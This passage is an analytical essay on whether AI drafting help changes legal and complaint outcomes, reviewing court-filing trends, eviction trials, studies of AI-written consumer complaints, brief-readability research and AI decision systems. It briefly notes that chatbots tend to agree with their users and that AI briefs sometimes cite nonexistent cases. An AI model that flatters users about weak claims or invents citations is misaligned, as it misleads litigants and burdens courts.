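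If AI accounts for even half of the additional court cases, it may have led to hundreds of extra settlements a year for people who would otherwise have received nothing, though some of them might have hired a lawyer instead and settled for more. The studies don't include the value of the settlements, and some could be token payments made to end a nuisance suit. Dismissals also rose, from about 1,200 a quarter to over 2,500, or about two and a half extra dismissals for each extra settlement. Those plaintiffs spent time and often a filing fee, and the people they sued also spent time and often money.

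Vermont is an example of how AI can help people who represent themselves without improving their odds of winning. Self-represented cases there rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal year 2024. Nearly all of the new plaintiffs were immigrants asking the court to make the immigration agency decide their long-delayed applications for green cards or other benefits. Online communities shared instructions, and one Reddit user described having Microsoft's free Copilot draft the petition and then paying a lawyer $150 to polish it. These plaintiffs wanted a decision, whatever it was, so if the agency makes one because they sued, they get what they wanted regardless of how the court records the end of the case.

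AI can also let a plaintiff sue when no lawyer will take the case. About 80 lawyers and legal organizations declined to take Nan Zhong's cases against four universities that had rejected his son. He and his son used AI to draft the complaints, and in August 2026 he partially defeated a motion to dismiss, Law360 Pulse reports. By contrast, an Ohio defense lawyer described a plaintiff who sued one of his firm's clients and filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court threw out her whole case, though he thought a lawyer could have won her something. AI could have helped Zhong and harmed her even if it wrote equally well for both, because without it he would not have sued, while she might have hired a lawyer.

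The success rate can even stay flat when AI improves people's chances. Suppose 100 people used to sue every month and 20 of them settled. AI then helps the same people present their claims better, and 26 settle, a gain of 6 percentage points. It also leads another 100 people with weaker claims to sue, and 14 of them settle. The total is now 40 settlements in 200 cases, which is still 20%.

Cohen-Sasson gives two reasons to expect the new cases to be weaker. First, writing a complaint used to take so much work that people with poor claims often gave up, and AI removes that work. Second, people who consulted a lawyer might hear that they had no case, while chatbots tend to agree with their users. The high share of first-time plaintiffs among the flagged complaints fits this account, but it is not direct evidence of how strong their claims are.

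AI could instead bring in people who have strong claims but can't write a complaint. The average case would then be stronger, so a flat success rate would mean that AI was also doing some harm, such as by inventing citations or leaving out facts. Shah and Levy take the stable outcomes as a sign that the quality of cases has barely changed. That follows only if AI doesn't affect the outcome of a case of a given quality, which is still in question.

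### Trials under way

A randomized trial could separate the effect of AI from changes in who sues. Stanford researchers are working with the Los Angeles County Superior Court on the largest relevant trial, which covers eviction cases. In 2023, more than half of the tenants there never filed an answer, and about a third of cases ended in a default judgment, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. Nearly 92% of landlords had a lawyer, compared with about 14% of tenants.

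*Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court* (Bernal and Caspi, 2026) is a registered plan for a study of 20,000 cases. The last digit of the case number determines which of ten groups a tenant is in. The clerk numbers cases in order of arrival, so assignment is close to random, and the researchers will check that the groups are similar. Each group gets one of five versions of the court's notice, with or without text reminders. One version is the current notice. The others use plainer language, and some include a link to the case documents or to an online tool for filing an answer.

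The trial randomizes notices, links and text messages, and the filing tool helps tenants fill in a form, so the trial does not test AI. It is still relevant because AI can't help a tenant who doesn't know that an answer is due. The main outcomes are whether the tenant files an answer or gets a lawyer, and whether the case ends in a default judgment, a dismissal or an order that allows an eviction.

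The trial has enough cases to reliably detect a rise as small as 3.1 percentage points, from about 40%, in the share of tenants who answer for each change to the notice, and 1.9 points for text reminders. The earlier New York eviction trial could reliably detect only differences of about 17 points or more. But the effect on evictions may be much smaller than the effect on answers. If a better notice leads 3 more tenants in 100 to answer and one of those three avoids eviction as a result, even this trial will probably not detect the reduction in evictions.

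The same team is developing three other tools that do use AI, according to Stanford's Rhode Center. One helps court staff spot legal defects when a debt collector asks for a default judgment. Another asks litigants about their situation and directs them to suitable legal help. The third is an online system for settling disputes. The team plans to evaluate all three, but they are separate from the trial of notices. The first may be the most relevant to people who never respond, because it could protect them without requiring them to do anything.

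A second registered trial, *Tenant information frictions and default judgments in eviction court*, randomly assigns eviction filings to one of three groups. Its treatment is also a text message to tenants.

None of these trials randomly offers people an AI system that drafts their legal documents. Such a trial would be difficult because many people who sue without a lawyer already use AI. If judges dismiss 60% of cases, reliably detecting a 3-point drop between groups takes about 4,200 people in each, and nearly ten times that many sued without a lawyer in federal court in 2025. But if the offer raised the share of people using AI from 50% to 70%, a 3-point benefit for each user would become a difference of only 0.6 points between the groups, and the trial would need about 105,000 people in each. Researchers would do better to recruit people who don't yet use AI, or to test a tool that is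 much better than the chatbots people already have.

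## Does AI-improved writing win more when relief is optional?

The best evidence on whether AI-written argument changes real decisions comes from complaints about financial companies, not from courts. Americans can complain about a bank, lender or credit bureau to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency. The agency forwards the complaint to the company, which usually answers within 15 days. The company chooses whether to pay the customer, offer another remedy such as new account terms, or only explain what happened.

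Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints*, analyzed 1,134,512 complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. They used a commercial detector to estimate which ones AI had written. The estimated AI-written share rose from almost zero before ChatGPT's release to 9.8% in March 2024. After the release, companies granted some form of relief in 49.3% of the likely-AI complaints and 39.9% of the likely-human ones.

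That gap of 9.4 percentage points is a correlation, and much of it is unrelated to writing. Companies grant relief more often for some problems than for others, and AI users may have had more of those problems. When the researchers compared complaints from the same month and area about the same issue, the gap shrank to about 4 points.

The comparison also leaves out many people who used AI lightly. The researchers counted a complaint as AI-written only if the detector was at least 99% sure, and as human only if it put the chance of AI at 5% or less. When they tested the detector on 100 older complaints edited by ChatGPT, at least a quarter fell short of the 99% mark. In a random sample of 300 likely-human complaints, 84 were exact copies of others, some perhaps from agents who file the same letter for many clients. If companies give form letters little weight, AI complaints could look good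 simply because they are not form letters. The researchers report that leaving out the copies did not change the direction or statistical significance of their results.

### Neighborhoods in place of a lottery

Even when complaints concern the same issue, people who use AI may differ from those who don't, so selection remains a problem. Shin and colleagues tried to remove it with an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects whether people use AI but doesn't otherwise affect the result. The lottery in a legal aid trial works this way because it changes only who has a lawyer. There was no such lottery for ChatGPT, so the researchers used two facts about each complainant's zip code from before its release: the share of households with internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. Higher values of both predicted more AI use.

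The method has three steps:

1. Predict each person's chance of using AI from those two facts, along with the month, the state, the type of complaint, and the area's income, education and employment.
2. Compare the prediction with what the person did. Someone who used AI despite a low predicted chance probably had a reason that the data don't record, such as unusual persistence or trouble with writing.
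3. Compare relief for AI and human complaints while adjusting for that difference, for the same background facts, and for a numerical summary of what the complaint was about.

The result was that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

This estimate is causal only if the neighborhood characteristics affect relief only through AI use, which is questionable. People in areas with many immigrants may use different banks or have different disputes, and people with good internet access may find it easier to send supporting documents. The adjustments account for some of these differences but probably not all.

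Shin and colleagues used 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT to check the assumption that internet access and language don't affect relief directly. If either did, it should have predicted relief in those years too, and neither clearly did. But in an earlier draft, *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2025) found that internet access on its own did predict relief before ChatGPT, and they advised caution about using it. The link was weaker in the published version, which also adjusts for what the complaints were about.

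A bigger problem is that the check is so weak that the assumption could pass it and still be badly wrong. In the fifth of areas with the most speakers of other languages, about 60% of residents speak one at home, compared with about 4% in the lowest fifth. The published figures imply that this difference raised AI use by only about 0.6 percentage points, because AI wrote only about 4% of complaints over the whole period. If AI adds 6.9 points to the chance of relief, relief rates in the two groups should differ by about 0.04 points, or 4 complaints in 10,000. The data from before ChatGPT can't rule out a direct effect of roughly half a point in either direction, which is more than ten times as large.

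The same arithmetic casts doubt on the published 95% interval, which extends only 2 points on either side of the estimate. Suppose we split the 244,407 complaints filed after ChatGPT's release into two halves, according to whether the neighborhood made AI use more or less likely. By chance alone, the difference between the halves' relief rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Even if we generously assume that AI use differed between the halves by one percentage point, dividing by that difference, as in the New York housing calculation, turns 0.2 points into 20. The 95% interval would then extend about 40 points on either side of the estimate.

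So most of the precision must come from somewhere other than the neighborhoods. It probably comes from the second step. How surprising it is that someone used AI depends much more on the month and the type of complaint than on the zip code, since almost nobody used it in December 2022 and nearly a tenth did by March 2024. The estimate then rests largely on the assumed form of the equations, and it does move when the form changes:

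| Method | Estimated gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 9.4 points |
| Same month, area and issue | About 4 points |
| Neighborhood method, published version | 6.9 points |
| Published version, text summary in both stages | 7.9 points |
| 2025 draft, main version | 10.3 points |
| 2025 draft, comparing complaints to the same company | About 4 points |
| 2025 draft, simpler linear equations | 30 points |

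(The two figures of about 4 points are rough conversions from the scale the researchers used.)

Shin and colleagues also compared areas where at least one AI complaint appeared with areas where none did. After ChatGPT's release, relief rose by 5.7 points more in the first group. Something besides AI writing must have contributed to a difference that large. If AI wrote one complaint in ten in those areas and each gained 6.9 points, the average would rise by only 0.7 points.

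Every estimate in the table is positive, which is some evidence of a gain. An increase of 4 to 7 points seems a reasonable guess, but the true uncertainty is much wider than the published interval.

### Did people with weaker prospects use AI more?

Shin and colleagues accounted for the effect of AI itself and found that people who were more likely than expected to use it were less likely to get relief. They call this negative selection and suggest that AI acts as an equalizer, helping people who would otherwise struggle to make their case.

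The evidence for negative selection comes from the gap between two estimates in the table. Comparing similar complaints gives a gain of about 4 points, and the neighborhood method gives 6.9. If 6.9 is right, the first estimate is too low, as it would be if AI users had worse prospects to begin with. But if the neighborhood method is off by a few points, the evidence for negative selection disappears.

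Most of the 9.4-point gap in the unadjusted comparison came from differences in timing, place and type of complaint, so on the recorded facts, AI users had better prospects than other people. They could still have needed help with writing. A person might have a common billing problem that companies often fix, but describe it so badly that the company would have missed the point without AI.

Some independent evidence supports the equalizer idea. AI use at first grew fastest in areas with many speakers of other languages, although the difference had mostly gone by 2024. GPT-4 also helped weaker law students most in the Minnesota experiment, but the experiment didn't measure who chooses to use AI.

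AI may also have led more people to complain, as it seems to have led more people to sue in federal court. Shin and colleagues accept that their data can't fully separate this effect from AI's effect on the letters.

### The same facts in a better letter

To isolate the effect of the writing, Shin and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,010 people in total. For the first two, they took 20 short complaints by real consumers and had ChatGPT edit each one to be clearer, more coherent or more professional, without changing the facts. Participants imagined that they handled complaints for a financial company. Each read five complaints about different problems and rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to offer money.

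| Experiment | Participants | Gain from AI editing (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 301 members of the public | 0.31 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 2 | 303 graduates who had worked in finance | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.49) |
| 3 | 406 people who had worked in finance, with edited and original letters of equal length | 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) |

Readers were randomly assigned which version to read, so these results are causal, unlike the complaint data. The third experiment used 50 new complaints and matched the length of the two versions, so length can't explain its gain. That gain was about half as large as in the other two experiments, which may mean that length explains part of the gain in those two, though the difference could be due to chance.

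An increase of 0.3 on a 7-point scale is small, but it could matter in close cases. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2. Suppose a company pays whenever a handler's rating passes some threshold, and 40% of complaints now pass. Raising every rating by 0.3 would bring that to about 46%, and raising it by 0.17 would bring it to about 43%. This crude conversion gives an increase of 3 to 6 percentage points, close to the more cautious estimates from the real complaints.

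In a pilot study, participants rated 108 older complaints whose outcomes the researchers knew. Complaints that companies had paid scored 4.75 on average, and those they had refused scored 4.20. AI editing therefore raised ratings by about half the difference between successful and failed complaints. This is a large share partly because participants could tell little from the letters alone. The letter should matter less when the decision-maker can check more of the facts, as a real handler can by opening the customer's account to see whether the bank charged the fee twice.

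AI editing also seems to help more when readers pay attention to style. In an experiment that appears only in the 2025 draft, 400 people with finance experience had to rate how clear or professional each letter was before deciding about money. AI editing produced a gain of one point, three times the gain in the published experiments. Complaint handlers don't have to rate the writing before they decide, so the smaller gains are more realistic.

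"Presentation" may also include how easy the facts are to find, not just polish. An angry customer might mention the double charge in the middle of a long paragraph about rude phone calls. Moving it to the first line adds no facts, but it may help the handler notice the charge. If AI helped this way, the handlers were making better-informed decisions, not superficial ones.

### From a complaints desk to a courtroom

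Writing probably matters more when a financial company decides a dispute than when a court does. The company is a party to the dispute, so it can pay to end it without deciding who is right. No opponent files a reply pointing out what the letter omits. The company also doesn't have to treat like cases alike or justify its decision to an appeals court. In a criminal case, the nearest equivalent is a letter asking the prosecutor to drop a charge, such as the one Ana's lawyer might send. The prosecutor can also agree without a hearing, but isn't deciding whether to spend the office's money on a settlement.

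The effect of better writing also depends on how often people succeed without it. Companies granted relief in about 40% of human-written complaints, so many cases were close. In the earlier model of close and hopeless cases, a rise in the success rate from 39.9% to 46.8% means that AI added about 0.18 to the score. The same improvement would add only about 1.4 percentage points for a group with a 3% success rate, which is roughly the rate implied earlier for immigrants without lawyers.

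The study also doesn't show whether the gain will last. AI had written fewer than a tenth of complaints when the data ended in March 2024, so a polished letter still stood out. Suppose a company has the budget to satisfy 40 customers in every 100 and picks the most convincing letters. AI users would then get relief that would otherwise have gone to other customers, and once everyone used AI, the company would still satisfy only 40. If the company instead helps anyone whose problem it can understand, everyone could gain from using AI. The data are consistent with both possibilities, and the experiments don't distinguish between them because participants read a mix of edited and unedited letters.

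Polished prose may also become a weaker sign of careful work. In Mixon (2026), *The brief on my desk is good*, a managing attorney at a California appeals court writes that good prose used to be evidence of a careful lawyer because it took so much work to produce. Now, he writes, "the polish proves nothing", and he checks whether the cited cases support the argument. Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, it reports that up to a third of the replies to its initial assessments in a small sample seemed to rely heavily on AI. Some were helpful, but others took caseworkers a long time to verify.

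### Do better briefs win in court?

Judges often say that clear writing matters, but studies of their decisions have had mixed results. The most relevant study concerns summary judgment, in which a judge decides a case without a trial because the important facts are not in dispute. Researchers compared the two sides' briefs in 327 American cases from 2009 to 2012. They used 50 readability formulas, which mostly measure things like word and sentence length, and combined the results into one score.

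The side asking for summary judgment had an estimated 42% chance of winning if its brief was far less readable than its opponent's and 85% if it was far more readable, though few cases come near either extreme. A readability advantage of one standard deviation was associated with a chance of winning about 6 percentage points above the 65% average. The association was clear in federal courts but not in state courts, although the difference between the two could easily be due to chance.

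This evidence doesn't show that readability caused the wins. A strong case is often easier to explain. A defendant can write "the plaintiff sued a year too late" in one short sentence, while the plaintiff may need three pages to explain why an exception applies. Better lawyers may also write more clearly and do everything else better. The researchers adjusted for lawyers' experience and firm size, neither of which predicted who won. That does little to rule out differences in skill, because experience was also a poor guide to how good a lawyer was in Travis County.

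Studies of appeals are no more conclusive. A study of 882 briefs from the U.S. Supreme Court, federal appeals courts and state supreme courts found no link between readability and winning, but a later analysis of Supreme Court briefs did find one. Feldman and Corley then found that writing quality may matter less at the Supreme Court than some lawyers had thought, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Does the Quality of Brief Writing Affect the Outcome of Supreme Court Decisions?* The Supreme Court is an unusual court to study because the justices have expert staff and many briefs on each case.

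Legal content may matter more than style. *Does Lawyering Matter?*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, used machine learning to predict summary judgment rulings from the text of the briefs. The best predictors were the number and pattern of citations to earlier cases, and how often other briefs cited the same cases. AI could help by making legal research cheap, but adding citations to a weak brief may achieve nothing, because a lawyer with the law on their side has more helpful cases to cite. In federal lawsuits, complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more citations than other complaints but ended in dismissal more often.

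Catching omissions is a more promising use of AI. The law professor Scott Moss reviewed plaintiffs' briefs in 102 employment cases and found that 72% left out key arguments and precedents. Plaintiffs with poor briefs lost 88% of the time, compared with 44% for those with good ones. Lawyers probably put less work into cases they expect to lose, so weaker cases may explain much of that gap. Still, a judge may never consider an argument that nobody makes, and AI could be good at checking drafts for missing arguments.

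Some researchers have tested how presentation affects judges by asking them to rate sample passages. The judges found plain language more persuasive than legal jargon, and briefs that told a strong story more persuasive than those that did not. Like the graders in the student experiments, though, these judges were not deciding a case.

### No test yet on judges

No published experiment appears to have tested AI-written or AI-edited argument on judges deciding real cases. The nearest blind test involved teaching. Stanford University (2026) reports that 16 law professors compared answers to students' contract law questions nearly 3,000 times and strongly preferred AI's answers to those of other professors. That suggests AI can explain law well to experts.

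In a test closer to advocacy, the appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky gave Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from a case he had argued at the Supreme Court, then had it answer the questions the justices had asked him. Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) describes the test, which he ran in July 2025. Many of the answers were plausible, though some missed the point of the question. The justices never heard them, so they could not have affected the decision. Moskovitz, another appellate lawyer, is less favorable in *Are AI-generated briefs persuasive?* (2026). He says AI briefs are well organized but experienced lawyers are still better at persuasion. This is the opinion of one lawyer who sells those skills, and newer models may already have made it out of date.

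A proper test would be fairly simple to design. Legal aid offices could finish their briefs as usual, randomly choose which ones get an AI edit, have a lawyer check the edited versions, and compare the rulings. To reliably detect a rise in the win rate from 65% to 71%, they would need nearly 1,000 motions in each group.

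## What happens when opponents and courts use AI too?

A trial that used AI to edit randomly chosen briefs would measure the benefit of AI when most opponents aren't using it. That benefit may shrink once everyone has AI, because opponents' arguments will also improve and judges will have more to read in the same number of hours. Some decision-makers will also use AI, which may respond to good writing differently than people do.

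### When both sides hire an expert

The clearest evidence on what happens when both sides get help predates today's AI. In *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl (2012) studied pay disputes between New Jersey public employers and their police and firefighters from 1978 to 1995. Each side made a final offer, and an arbitrator had to pick one of the two. Either side could hire an expert, usually a lawyer, to prepare and argue its case.

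The table shows how often the employer won. The case counts come from a companion article, Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*.

| | Union had no expert | Union had an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Employer had no expert | 41% (61 cases) | 19% (253 cases) |
| Employer had an expert | 71% (79 cases) | 45% (421 cases) |

Hiring an expert was associated with an increase in the employer's win rate of 30 percentage points if the union had no expert and 26 if it had one. Unions gained by similar amounts when they hired experts. But when both sides hired experts, employers won about as often as when neither did.

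Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by hiring an expert, whatever the other side does, so both hire one. The outcome is then roughly the same as if neither had, except that both sides have paid for an expert. Both sides had experts in 31% of cases in 1978 and in 82% by the end of the period.

The cancellation may not be exact. With only 61 cases in which neither side had an expert, the true difference between the 41% and the 45% could be anywhere from about −9 to 17 points. The experts also weren't assigned at random, so employers and unions with stronger cases may have been more likely to hire one. A similar pattern appeared in Pittsburgh, where arbitrators decided lawsuits over debts, injuries and broken contracts. Plaintiffs were awarded 60% of what they claimed when neither side had a lawyer and 65% when both did, compared with 82% when only the plaintiff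 had one and 24% when only the defendant did.

The experts may also have made decisions more accurate even if the win rate stayed stable. Suppose the employer deserves to win 45 of 100 disputes. If arbitrators get 70% of cases right, the employer wins 48. If experts on both sides help arbitrators get 90% right, the employer wins 46. The win rate hardly changes, but wrong decisions fall from 30 to 10. AI on both sides could likewise make courts more accurate without helping either side on average.

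If help on one side cancels out help on the other, the side that has none now also stands to benefit from getting it. In eviction cases around Memphis, for example, nearly all landlords had a lawyer and hardly any tenants did. Giving those tenants help is like moving from a dispute where only the opponent has an expert to one where both sides do. The gains that lawyers achieved in housing trials mostly came against landlords who already had lawyers, so those gains would shrink only if landlords' lawyers responded by working harder or better. AI may let them do that, but if it helps novices more than experts, as it did with law students, the gap between the two sides should still narrow.

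A person's conversations with a chatbot can also become evidence for their opponent. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026) reports that a federal judge in New York refused to let a defendant withhold his conversations with Claude about his defense. Claude was not a lawyer, and the defendant had not used it at his lawyer's direction. But a judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's ChatGPT material, so the law is unsettled. If Ana, the invented shoplifting defendant, tells a chatbot what happened in the shop, the prosecutor might read it.

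### Cases without an opponent

Some decisions have no active opponent. At a federal disability hearing, usually nobody argues against the claimant. If AI helps one claimant put the right medical test result in the file, nobody responds with a better argument for refusing benefits, and the next claimant can gain in the same way. Requests to waive a court fee or accept a late appeal are often unopposed too.

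People's gains from AI help can still cancel each other out if the decision-maker can grant only a fixed amount, as when a company has a set budget for complaints or a treatment program has 50 places. A prosecutor who drops every case with a serious gap in the evidence has no such limit, and could drop more cases if more defense lawyers found the gaps.

Ana's prosecutor is both her opponent and her decision-maker, and could use AI to write a firm reply to her lawyer's letter. But facts are harder to rebut than rhetoric. If the lawyer's AI finds security footage of Ana paying for the cosmetics, the footage will still be evidence that she paid, however well written the reply is.

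### The judge's limited time

Anand Shah, whose study with Levy measured the rise in self-represented lawsuits, said that "judges still only have 24 hours in a day" (quoted in Simple Justice, *Tuesday Talk: Will AI Overwhelm The Legal System?*, 2026). A judge with 40 hours to read 80 filings can give each one 30 minutes. With 120 filings, each gets 20 minutes, which is too short to follow an argument that takes 25, even in cases where nobody used AI.

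One Minnesota case shows how AI can add to a court's work without changing the result. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, a man sued his ex-wife, her lawyer and a state judge after a divorce, and the federal court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. Three months later he submitted a typed complaint, written with ChatGPT and Claude, and 50 additional filings. Judge Patrick Schiltz dismissed the case again, this time in a 14-page ruling, and ordered that any further filings from the man be "shredded without any additional notice."

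Other courts have restricted individual filers. Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*, describes a Florida man who had filed more than 70 documents in a criminal case since April 2025, many of them AI-generated. In November 2026 an appeals court ordered the clerk to reject anything more from him unless a lawyer in good standing signs it. Courts can impose such limits on people who keep filing frivolous or harassing cases, whether or not AI wrote them. In October, a federal judge in Alaska moved to require court approval for new filings by a plaintiff who had brought 71 lawsuits in a year (Alaska News, *Federal judge moves to restrict filings by plaintiff who brought 71 lawsuits*, 2026).

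These restrictions protect judges' time for other people's cases, but they could also block a good claim that the same person brings later, especially if they can't afford a lawyer to sign it. Courts can also suspect people who say they didn't use AI. In September 2026, the same Florida appeals court accused a family lawyer of filing "AI slop" and warned that courts could "drown in a flood of filings". The lawyer denied using AI to write court documents (Wilkins, 2026, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad*).

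Long filings may lead to a larger settlement even if they don't persuade the judge. Employers' lawyers told Bloomberg Government that workers without lawyers use AI to produce large volumes of filings and complex document requests, which lengthens cases and raises their settlement value. These lawyers have an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, because an employer that expects to spend $20,000 answering motions may prefer to settle for $10,000 even if the case is weak.

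### Does polish still mean anything?

AI can produce the headings and citations of a professional brief from a few short prompts, so a polished filing may no longer help a judge identify the serious cases.

Suppose a quarter of the complaints from self-represented plaintiffs are strong, and that before AI, 60% of the strong ones and 10% of the weak ones look professional. Then 67% of professional-looking complaints are strong, compared with 13% of amateurish ones. If AI makes 90% of both strong and weak complaints look professional, only 25% of professional-looking complaints are strong, the same share as among all complaints, so a judge learns nothing from the polish.

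This change hurts people who used to stand out, but it helps people with strong claims who write badly, because the judge no longer has a reason to put them in the 13% group. The judge can also go back to asking what the complaint alleges and whether the evidence supports it, which takes longer than judging by appearances but is fairer.

Clearer filings could also save judges work. A judge reading a rambling complaint has to work out what the plaintiff is claiming before deciding whether the claim has merit. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, said her court had seen "better pleadings" and more informed responses to motions to dismiss, Bloomberg Government reports. She also described a brief that seemed to make sense until she found it cited nonexistent cases.

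Judges save time overall only if AI reduces the time they spend on each filing by enough to outweigh the increase in filings. If AI cuts that time from 60 minutes to 40 but leads to 50% more filings, the total stays the same. Actual growth has been much larger. By mid-2025, log entries in the first 180 days of self-represented federal cases were 158% above their earlier average, according to The Decoder. Each entry would have to take about 61% less time to keep the total from rising, which seems unlikely because someone still has to check the citations.

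In a reply to Shah and Levy published by Georgetown Law, Jason Tashea objects to calling these people a burden, since they are using the only help they can afford and nobody has shown that AI made their cases weaker. It is fair not to blame them, but even a strong case takes time to read. Shah and Levy propose that courts could add capacity by letting judges use AI for drafting, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower tier that handles the simplest cases mostly with AI.

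### Debt collectors and bulk filing

Tashea also points out that companies can use AI to file lawsuits, and that a handful of companies bring most of the debt cases he calls predatory. He cites evidence that companies filing in state courts already use AI, particularly for debt collection, but he doesn't estimate how much it has increased their filings.

Cheaper drafting could lead a company that sues in bulk to file many more cases. Suppose a debt collector expects to recover an average of $84 from suing over a $300 debt, because some defendants will contest the case and others will never pay. If the filing fee and paperwork cost $100, the collector won't sue. If AI lowers the total to $75, the collector will sue, and may file thousands of these cases.

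Most debt defendants lose by default, so a collector using AI usually faces no opposing argument, and the two sides' gains from AI don't cancel out. Stanford researchers are developing a tool to check a collector's paperwork before a default judgment. It might help these defendants more than a chatbot that writes excellent answers to the lawsuit.

### Judges who receive algorithmic advice

Many judges now use AI in some form. Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports a survey by Northwestern University researchers in which just over 22% of judges used AI tools weekly or daily. The best evidence on how automated advice affects judges' decisions comes from an older, much simpler tool, a statistical score that predicts whether a person will reoffend.

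Virginia courts have used such scores since the early 2000s to recommend alternatives to jail, such as probation, for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) summarizes a study of more than 50,000 drug, fraud and larceny convictions in the state. The recommendations raised low-risk offenders' chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Jail terms for people with a recommendation were nearly a month shorter on average.

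The advice did not remove the racial gap in sentencing. Judges were more likely to reject the tool's recommendation of an alternative to jail if the offender was Black. Black offenders were 6% less likely to receive an alternative than similar White offenders, and their jail terms averaged a month longer.

In the study, Yi-Jen Ho concludes that following the tool's advice reduces both incarceration and reoffending. The evidence on reoffending is weak. About 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative, compared with about 26% when the judge chose incarceration instead. But the people judges jailed may have seemed riskier to them for reasons the score left out.

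The first part is also doubtful for defendants as a whole. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied what appears to be the same tool, comparing defendants before and after it was introduced with defendants it did not cover. Sentences fell for people with low scores but rose for people with high ones, so there was no net change in incarceration. Judges diverted fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for diversion, and seemed to use the scores less over time. Racial disparities did not detectably change statewide, but grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence.

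A recommendation could still matter to an individual defendant. Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff, who should otherwise be very similar. Those who barely qualified for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. In Travis County, a lawyer one standard deviation better than average reduced the chance of jail by less than one percentage point, although those were misdemeanor cases.

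When a score depends on facts such as a person's age and past convictions, better writing can't change it, but a lawyer or an AI tool can check whether those facts are right. Near the cutoff, one wrongly recorded conviction could decide the recommendation. Persuasion matters again once the judge has the recommendation, because the judge can ignore it. Virginia judges were often lenient with young defendants despite their high scores, which suggests that an argument about youth can outweigh a prediction. The Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool* requires a human to make the decision and allows lawyers to challenge an AI recommendation.

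### When AI makes the decision

A company or agency could instead let AI decide. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) tested three AI systems on complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the source of the data on AI-written complaints. Two were small OpenAI models, and the third, Jev, gives a probability for each possible remedy. For the main test, Priest had AI rewrite 1,000 complaints in 36 styles that varied the writer's apparent age, education, social class and location, with instructions to keep every fact the same. The systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money, and money.

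| System | Two versions of a complaint got different decisions about money | Complaints where the 36 versions did not all get the same decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% of the time | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6% to 3.3% | 10.0% to 12.6% |

Some of the rewrites changed a fact. Two other AI models checked a sample, and one flagged important changes in 3.3% of them and the other in 11.7%. But the decisions varied almost as much among the rewrites that neither model had flagged.

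Most of this variation was closer to random than to a reward for good writing. Complaints that seemed to come from older, better-educated or wealthier people did slightly better, but the groups' chances of receiving money differed by at most half a percentage point. That is much smaller than the 4 to 7 points that AI-written complaints may have gained when companies made the decisions. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Priest varied social style and did not try to make the complaints more persuasive. Still, polish alone may help less than it does now if AI makes the decisions.

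The facts in a complaint mattered far more than its style. Priest also edited complaints to add a documented bank error that had cost the customer money, or to make the problem the customer's own fault. GPT-4o-mini's rate of awarding money differed by 91.5 percentage points between these two versions. Across the three systems, such changes in the facts had 49 to 387 times as much effect as the largest difference between styles. Legal help that uncovers the bank's error would therefore be very valuable. But the systems were given only the complaint, so an invented error would have had the same effect.

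When outcomes vary with wording, people who can test many versions of a complaint also have an advantage. GPT-4o-mini awarded money in 8.6% of all versions, but at least 14.6% of the complaints won money in at least one version. Someone who could try all 36 versions on the same system and submit the most successful one would raise their chance of winning money by at least 6 percentage points without adding any facts. Rewriting every complaint in one standard style before the decision did not clearly solve this problem. It nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's education and class gaps, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make decisions on individual complaints detectably more consistent.

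## How large is the likely effect of AI legal help?

No published study appears to have measured how AI help for defense lawyers changes their clients' outcomes. We can still make a rough estimate by multiplying four quantities, one for each thing that has to go right for the tool to affect the decision. Only one of the four comes from data on real cases, so the result is a guess, but readers can replace any assumption and see how much the estimate changes.

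### An estimate for appointed misdemeanor lawyers

Consider lawyers whom a court appoints to defend people charged with misdemeanors. The estimate needs these inputs:

- **Use (assumption): 0.7.** Lawyers use AI well in 70% of their cases.
- **Quality gain (assumption): 0.5.** In those cases, AI makes the lawyer half a standard deviation better.
- **Effect of quality on outcomes (measured): 2.4 points.** This is how much a lawyer one standard deviation better raised the chance of dismissal in Travis County.
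- **Share that survives the other side's response (assumption): 0.75.** Prosecutors with AI of their own cancel a quarter of the gain.

The product is 0.7 × 0.5 × 2.4 × 0.75 = 0.63 percentage points, or 63 more dismissals per 10,000 cases. In Travis County, the dismissal rate would rise from 52.8% to about 53.4%.

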